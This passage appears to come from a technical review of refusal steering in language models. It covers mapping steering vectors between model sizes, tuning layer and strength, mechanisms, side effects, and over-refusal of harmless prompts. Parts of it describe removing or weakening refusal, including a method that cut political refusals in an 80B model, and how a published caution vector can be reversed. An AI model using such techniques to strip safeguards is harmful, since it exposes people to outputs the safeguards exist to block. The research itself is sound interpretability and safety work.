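Models of different sizes can have different numbers of layers (Gemma 2 2B has 26 and Gemma 2 9B has 42), so researchers usually pair layers at the same relative depth. Vitenko took the source direction from about 70 per cent of the way through the 1.7B model and added it at the same relative depth in each larger model. In a small sweep on the 8B model, steering at layers 22 to 30 had similar effects and steering at layer 18 was too weak, so an approximate match was enough.

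Bello and colleagues also recommend similar relative depth, but they list layer 20 for both Gemma models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and about halfway through the larger. For the refusal test, they searched each model for layers where steering worked and fitted the map between those layers. They also outlined a map that predicts each target layer from all the source layers, with a separate matrix for every pair, but did not train it because it would take too many resources. For the two Gemma models, it would need 1,092 matrices with about 9 billion parameters in total, as many as the 9B model has.

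Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, found a much cheaper way to use all the layers. They first mix the source layers for each target layer l:

mix_l = Σ_j w_lj h_j

A learned attention step computes the weights w_lj from the source model's activations, so they depend on the prompt. The weights are positive and add up to 1. For instance, target layer 10 might draw half its mixture from source layer 7 and the rest from layers 6 and 8. A single matrix and a small network, shared by all layers, then convert each mixture to the target model's space.

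They trained such maps for 42 ordered pairs of instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data came from about 1,000 conversations, and they used only the last token of each prompt. When they mapped from a smaller to a larger model, the larger model's true activation was the closest match to the mapped one in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent with relative depth. Overlap in the top five predicted next tokens rose only from 0.435 to 0.449, so the better match in activations had little effect on predictions.

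The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each target layer drew on a band of neighbouring source layers. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layer correspondence is inherently many-to-many, though their comparisons suggest that varying the weights with the prompt matters more than combining several layers. On a measure of how well texts keep the same nearest neighbours, the full method averaged 0.42. Two versions with fixed learned weights averaged 0.37 and 0.34, while simple matching by relative depth scored about 0.38 to 0.40.

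This limits the benefit for steering, because a vector computed in advance cannot depend on the prompt. Their method instead computes the change separately for each prompt, which takes about 0.06 milliseconds but requires a trained map in each direction. In a test of removing refusal, it transferred the effect better than the other alignment methods did.

In the same study, Sudakov and colleagues also transferred probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, for detecting false answers to trivia questions. Such probes could be used to decide when a model should abstain. They were scored by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a larger model's probe was applied to a smaller model's mapped activations, the study's method scored 0.693 and relative depth scored 0.664. In the direction that matters here, applying a small model's probe to a larger model's activations, the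 scores were 0.658 and 0.654, a difference within the variation between training runs. For now, relative depth seems a reasonable default for carrying a tool from a small model to a larger one in the same family.

### When a map is worth its cost

The main objection to mapping a direction is that finding a native one in the larger model takes little data. Arditi and colleagues needed only about 300 prompts to extract and select a refusal direction, and Bello and colleagues built their native direction from 256. If a prompt averages 30 tokens, 256 prompts come to about 7,700 tokens. Bello and colleagues' map needed ten million tokens, about 1,300 times as many, and both models had to process them.

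A map also doesn't give researchers any new access, because fitting one requires recording the larger model's activations, and anyone who can do that can run the contrasting prompts through the larger model instead. Mapped directions and directions found in the larger model itself both need a steering strength tuned on that model, so mapping doesn't save any tuning work.

A lack of labelled examples is a better reason to use a map, but it applies only in some cases. Labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" describe the prompts, so researchers can reuse them with any model. For abstention, the useful labels depend on the model, because they record which questions it gets wrong. Collecting them for a large model means generating and grading its answers to many questions. A map could avoid that work if the small model's direction for "I don't know this" has the same meaning in the larger model.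 That is uncertain, because the two models get different questions wrong, and the probe's score of 0.658 is only modestly encouraging.

A map can also be useful when the source direction took a lot of compute to make. Before building N, for example, Vitenko trained the translator models on about 900,000 text positions. Fitting a map should take far less compute than training new translators for a 235B model, though Vitenko did not measure either. But a method that needs this much compute should first have to outperform a simple alternative. On easy problems, telling the 1.7B model to be concise saved 37 per cent of tokens, compared with 43 per cent for N.

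The last possibility is to reuse one map for many directions. If fitting the map takes F tokens and each native extraction takes c, the map saves tokens after F/c directions. With ten million tokens for fitting and 7,700 per direction, that is about 1,300 directions. A map fitted on 47,000 positions would reach that point after about six, although the true figure is higher because the models had to process much more text than the positions Vitenko recorded. Huang and colleagues' results with maps fitted on other concepts suggest that such reuse is possible, with some loss.

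Someone with access to the larger model's activations should therefore normally extract the refusal direction from that model. Anyone who needs a map for another behaviour can still compare this native direction with the mapped one. The comparison is an easy way to check whether the map preserves a known behaviour before using it for a direction that has no native version.

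## Setting layer and strength in the larger model, and the side effects

A researcher with a direction in the larger model's activation space, whether native or mapped, still has to choose a layer, the tokens to steer and a steering strength. A bad choice can make a good direction look useless, or make the model refuse everything.

### Where to add the vector

Steering usually works best near the middle of a model. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer of two chat models on multiple-choice questions and chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen 1.5 14B. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) got their best vectors for refusal from layer 15 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. All five layers are between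 40 and 58 per cent of the way through their models. In an 80-layer model, that range still covers about 14 layers.

Steering can also work in later layers. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) ranked the layers of Qwen3-Next-80B by how well an activation's position along the refusal vector correlated with the strength of the model's refusal. The correlation peaked at 0.835 in layer 42, late in the network. A high correlation shows that refusal is easy to read from a layer, but adding a vector there may not have the most effect. They excluded the last 5 per cent of layers because steering there can corrupt the output.

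Most refusal studies add the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tested steering only a random share of tokens. As that share grew, Gemma 2 2B's output became less fluent and more repetitive when steered away from toxic text. Steering fewer tokens generally required a stronger push on each one, so a strength tuned for steering every token will probably be too weak if only half are steered.

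Steering strength has no standard value. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning, in which too little steering changes nothing and too much harms performance. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that they became stronger as the steering strength, α, rose, then weaker as it rose further. A weak result could therefore mean that α is too low or too high.

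The usual solution is to try many combinations on held-out prompts:

1. Use one set of prompts to compute the vector.
2. Steer the model on a second set, the validation set, with each combination of layer and strength.
3. Keep the best combination and measure it once on a third set.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tunes refusal steering in this way. The third set is necessary because the best of many noisy scores usually overstates that setting's true success rate. If 110 settings all had a true success rate of 50 per cent, and their errors were independent, the best one would score about 72 per cent on 32 prompts by luck.

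### Why harmful and harmless prompts both need scores

A model that refuses everything scores perfectly on harmful prompts, so steering also needs to be tested on harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that increasing the steering strength raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together until both were near their maximum. Directions taken from other kinds of refusal, such as declining incomplete requests, produced the same trade-off slightly more gradually. The steered models differed mainly in how they worded their refusals.

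Suppose the model refuses 85 per cent of harmful prompts and 4 per cent of harmless ones at a strength of 1, but 98 per cent of harmful prompts and 60 per cent of harmless ones at a strength of 2. A search that measures only refusals of harmful prompts would select 2, at which the model refuses too many harmless prompts to be of much use.

García-Ferrero and colleagues built this check into an automatic search. They first kept the settings that changed refusal by at least a target amount, then chose the one that least disturbed 128 ordinary conversations. They measured the disturbance as

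L = average of |s_steered(x) − s_unsteered(x)|

where s(x) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a fixed answer. This is cheap because the model doesn't have to write new replies for a judge to score.

To select a setting that adds caution, the same rule could require a minimum refusal rate on harmful prompts and then minimise L on harmless ones. But ordinary conversations contain few harmless requests that sound harmful, such as the XSTest question about killing a Python process, so the harmless set should include some of these.

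### Using separation to shorten the search

Testing every layer at every strength takes a lot of runs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* shortens the search by first measuring how well the two groups of training activations separate along the steering vector at each layer. For an activation a, it calculates a position

κ = 2(a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

where v is the difference in means and μ is the midpoint between the two averages. This puts the average of one group at +1 and the other at −1. The discriminability index d′ is the gap between those averages divided by the typical spread:

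d′ = |mean(κ₊) − mean(κ₋)| / √[½(var(κ₊) + var(κ₋))]

The gap is always 2, so d′ depends only on the spread. With a spread of 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. Doubling the spread halves d′ and makes the groups overlap more.

Calculating d′ requires no extra runs, because the researcher already has the activations from building the vector. A full search of 22 layers at five strengths took 110 steered runs, while testing only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15. On multiple-choice questions about five behaviours, in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, those three layers recovered a median of 97 per cent of the best layer's improvement. The layer with the highest d′ recovered 83 per cent on its own.

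For written replies, the results depended on which activations were used to build the vector. With activations averaged over whole replies, the top layer recovered a median of 89 per cent and the top three recovered 100 per cent. With activations from just before the reply, where refusal directions usually come from, the medians were 80 and 99 per cent. Some results were far below these medians. For hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, the top layer scored 0.44 and the best of the top three scored 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the best layer overall.

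The search also needed a fluency check, because a judge can mistake nonsense for the desired behaviour. A setting counted only if more than 28 of its 32 validation replies were reasonably fluent. For refusal, a similar check would catch incoherent replies that contain "I can't".

Refusal was not one of the five behaviours, and other evidence on separation is mixed. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that measures of separation did not predict which behaviours steering could change. Which layer is best for one behaviour is a different question, so both results may be right. Searching only the top three layers seems a reasonable way to save work for refusal, as long as the researcher checks the result on held-out prompts.

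The method saves less for a mapped direction, because calculating d′ requires the same activations from the larger model that would give a native direction.

### Whether steering weakens as models grow

The main evidence that larger models are harder to steer comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They built refusal vectors for the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models from pairs of multiple-choice answers. They then added each vector at one layer at a time and recorded the change in the probability of the refusing answer. The largest change at any layer got smaller as the models got bigger, and they fitted this curve:

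y = 0.081 + 2.4 exp(−0.42x)

Here y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters, evidently in billions. The curve gives effects of about 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B. Nearly all of the decline is therefore between 7B and 13B, even though the step from 13B to 70B is a fivefold increase in size.

The curve's close fit is weak evidence for a scaling law, because the curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three model sizes. It also predicts an impossible change in probability, greater than 1, for models below about 2.3 billion parameters.

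The settings could explain much of the decline. Ali and colleagues set each vector's length to the average length of the differences it came from, and they don't report trying other strengths. If the larger model's activations are longer relative to its vector, the same method changes them proportionally less. They also steered only one layer at a time, out of 32 in the 7B model and 80 in the 70B model. For larger models, they suggest trying longer vectors and steering several layers next.

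Measuring the effect as a probability could also exaggerate the decline. If steering raises the refusing answer's logit by 1 relative to the other answer's, a refusal probability of 60 per cent rises to 80, but one of 90 per cent rises only to 96. A larger chat model that already favours refusal would therefore seem harder to steer, even if the vector moved its logits just as far. Ali and colleagues similarly suggest that safety training leaves less room to increase refusal than to reduce it.

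They attribute the effect of size to the extra computation a larger model does after the steered layer, which drowns out the vector. This may be true, but later results show that large models can still be steered. García-Ferrero and colleagues chose settings separately for each model and reduced refusals of politically sensitive questions by 69 percentage points in an 80B model, compared with 56 and 47 points in two 4B models. Vitenko also tuned the strength for each model and obtained similar effects on expressed doubt in models of up to 235B parameters.

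Those studies used different models and behaviours, so they don't show what a stronger vector would have done to Llama 2 70B. A direct test would repeat the Llama 2 experiment, tuning the strength for each model size and measuring the effect in logits. Until someone runs that test, failing to steer a large model at a fixed strength taken from a small one is weak evidence that the large model can't be steered.

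### What a refusal vector does inside the model

Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector changes the layers that follow it. Much of their study concerns attention, which does two jobs. It first gives each token so far a weight, which determines where the model looks. It then copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. If we leave out a rescaling step, the output of one head for token i is

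output_i = Σ_j a_ij W h_j

where a_ij is the weight on token j, h_j is that token's activation and the matrix W determines what the head copies. The weights add up to 1. Steering adds αs to every activation, so if the weights stay the same, the output becomes

output_i = Σ_j a_ij W h_j + αWs

The extra term, αWs, doesn't depend on the prompt or on the head's attention weights. When Cheng and colleagues translated such terms into vocabulary scores, the term for one head in Gemma 2 2B gave high scores to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". This method produced meaningful words even for a trained steering vector that produced only unrelated fragments when they translated it directly.

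To find out which effects matter, they steered the models on 100 harmless prompts while blocking one effect at a time. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Effect blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 97 | 98 |
| Changes in where attention looks | 97 | 86 | 93 |
| All changes in what attention copies | 43 | 1 | 51 |
| The vector's direct effect on what attention copies | 65 | 11 | 81 |
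| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 71 | 47 | 38 |

Cheng and colleagues found that fixing the attention weights at their unsteered values hardly reduced refusal, while blocking changes in what attention copies reduced it greatly. Across this test and a similar one on harmful prompts, the average losses were 8.83 and 64 percentage points, respectively.

The vector seems to act through the MLPs as well as through attention. Blocking its direct effect on the MLPs caused an average drop of 45 points, close to the 47-point drop from blocking its direct effect on what attention copies. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the effect on the MLPs reduced refusal much more. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the MLPs closely.

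They also found that between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections after the steered layer were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect. In Gemma and Llama, they compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from two kinds of training. Cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections their effects relied on overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. A mapped vector might therefore work well even if its cosine similarity to the native one is low, so it is better to compare the replies the two vectors produce.

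Cheng and colleagues found that refusal vectors kept most of their effect after the entries with the least influence on the output were set to zero, about 85 per cent of entries in Gemma, 88 per cent in Qwen and 96 per cent in Llama. Even zeroing entries at random did little harm up to about 40 per cent. This redundancy may help mapped vectors too, although a bad map can put wrong values in the entries that matter as well as losing some.

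García-Ferrero and colleagues, by contrast, describe refusal as spread over many dimensions, because the ten largest entries of their vector made up only 1.9 per cent of its total magnitude. Both findings can be true, because a large entry may have little influence on the output. But Cheng and colleagues studied only models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, each at a single layer, so it is unclear whether so few entries would be enough in an 80B model.

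### Why steering fails on some behaviours and inputs

Steering can work on average and still do the opposite of what the researcher wants on many inputs. Tan and colleagues measured this on 40 sets of questions, mostly about personality and opinions. For each question, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They fitted a straight line to these differences and called its slope the steerability. For several behaviours, the slope was negative on almost half the questions, meaning that the vector pushed the model the wrong way.

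The format of the questions was part of the cause. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled "A", and others when it was labelled "B" or when it was "Yes". Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training examples, so balancing alone did not prevent the problem. They also found that vectors transferred less well between two versions of a prompt if the unsteered model behaved differently on them. This is a problem for steering, because people use it to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

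Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model. The steerability rankings of the 40 sets in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B had a correlation of 0.77, even though the models differ in size, developer and training data. Tests on a small model may therefore show, with less compute, which behaviours are worth trying to steer in a larger one.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the training activations. He tested 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all samples in the wrong direction, and the rate for individual behaviours ranged from 3 to 50 per cent. Two measurements predicted which behaviours would steer well: d′, and how closely the difference within each pair of examples agreed with the average difference.

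For instance, two pairs with differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an average of (3, 0). Each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average, so the vector describes both pairs well. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with that average, so the vector misses most of what changes in either pair.

Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, but no kind of prompt was clearly best, and all of them tended to fail on the same behaviours. He concludes that a single direction is too simple for behaviours that the model represents non-linearly.

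Steering with more directions may not be enough either. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* steered with up to five directions at once in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For refusals in general contexts, rather than for safety, even five directions did not capture the whole behaviour. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may therefore work poorly for making it decline for other reasons.

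### Changing one kind of refusal and not another

A company might want its model to avoid political arguments but still answer everything else. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried to separate refusals of this kind from safety refusals. Simple searches for refusal phrases missed many of the refusals, because the models often changed the subject or repeated a government's position. They therefore had a judge model label each answer +1 for a refusal or −1 for a real answer, and combined the labels into a score for each prompt:

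c(x) = Σ_k w_k z_k

Here z_k is the label of answer k, and w_k is larger for answers that the model was more likely to give. The score runs from −1 to 1, and prompts with stronger scores count for more in the group averages. In practice, w_k may have had no effect, because the paper reports generating five answers per prompt with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so should give the same answer five times.

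They then adjusted the difference in means for how much activations vary across prompts that the model answers:

v ∝ (Σ_N + λI)⁻¹(μ_P − μ_N)

μ_P and μ_N are the weighted averages for refused and answered prompts, Σ_N is the covariance matrix of the answered group, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose the difference in means is (2, 2), and the two entries vary independently across answered prompts with variances of 4 and 1. With λ close to zero, the result is proportional to (0.5, 2). The method relies less on the first entry because it varies a lot even when the model isn't refusing.

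They compared four versions of the vector in the 80B model, using a training set that included mathematics, code and ordinary conversation. The model originally refused 92 per cent of sensitive political questions and 99 per cent of harmful requests.

| Vector | Political questions refused (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference in means | 59 | 92 |
| With covariance adjustment | 67 | 87 |
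| With weighting | 34 | 84 |
| With both | 24 | 99 |

Only the version with both changes kept the safety refusals intact. The same method worked less well in the two 4B models, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 78 per cent in one and from 99 to 55 per cent in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that smaller models represent different types of refusal less distinctly than larger models do.

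Size can't be the whole explanation, since the other three vectors also weakened safety in the 80B model. With a narrower training set about China, that model refused only 90 per cent of harmful requests even under the combined method. The automatic search scored only political questions and ordinary conversations, so it didn't check safety. An operator who wants to preserve safety refusals should add harmful requests to the validation set, whatever the size of the model.

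The same vector could also increase refusal. On questions about politics around the world, the 80B model's refusal rate rose from 25 to nearly 50 per cent with little effect on 100 general prompts. It reached 72 per cent with a modest rise in refusals of general prompts. When García-Ferrero and colleagues tried to reach 100 per cent, the model refused most general prompts too. They suggest switching the vector on only for certain prompts, which would require a separate test of each prompt's topic.

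### Lost capability and other side effects

Over-refusal is the most obvious side effect of a refusal vector, but steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to refusal. The 80B model steered with the combined vector lost less than one percentage point on school maths problems and about two on programming, but its score on engineering exam questions fell from 77 to 68 per cent. Most of that loss would not have shown up in a general check on easy tasks.

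*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering towards honesty and compassion made Qwen3.6-27B's replies less coherent at higher strengths.

Other changes are harder to anticipate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, increasing one behaviour could strengthen a second, while increasing the second weakened the first. The cosine similarity between two vectors can't explain this alone, because it is the same in both directions. Measuring side effects in the target model is therefore safer than inferring them from the angles between vectors.

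Overlap does matter for safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for unrelated behaviours can change how well a model resists harmful requests, partly because they contain some of the refusal direction. Removing that part from the vector before using it consistently reduced the effect across several sizes of Qwen. If r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

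v′ = v − (v · r)r

This doesn't remove the effect completely, and it only applies to vectors that aren't meant to change refusal. But it is an easy precaution for someone who wants to steer tone or brevity without affecting safety.

An operator should also compare steering with prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested a range of steering methods on two models and found that none balanced changing the target behaviour and avoiding side effects better than prompting did. Methods that train the vector generally did better than those that compute it directly, such as difference in means. Steering could still produce larger changes in behaviour than prompting, because its strength is adjustable. For a modest increase in caution, a system prompt is therefore the obvious thing to try first.

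### Publishing a direction

Reversing the sign of a vector that makes a model more cautious weakens refusal, so publishing the vector also gives people a way to make the model less cautious. *Sweep Less, Steer More* includes its code and prompts but omits trained vectors and exact settings for any behaviour that someone could use to compromise a model's safeguards. Cheng and colleagues argue that the benefits of their research outweigh the risks, partly because refusal steering requires access to a model's weights. That requirement limits misuse of private models but offers little protection for the open models used in most of these studies.
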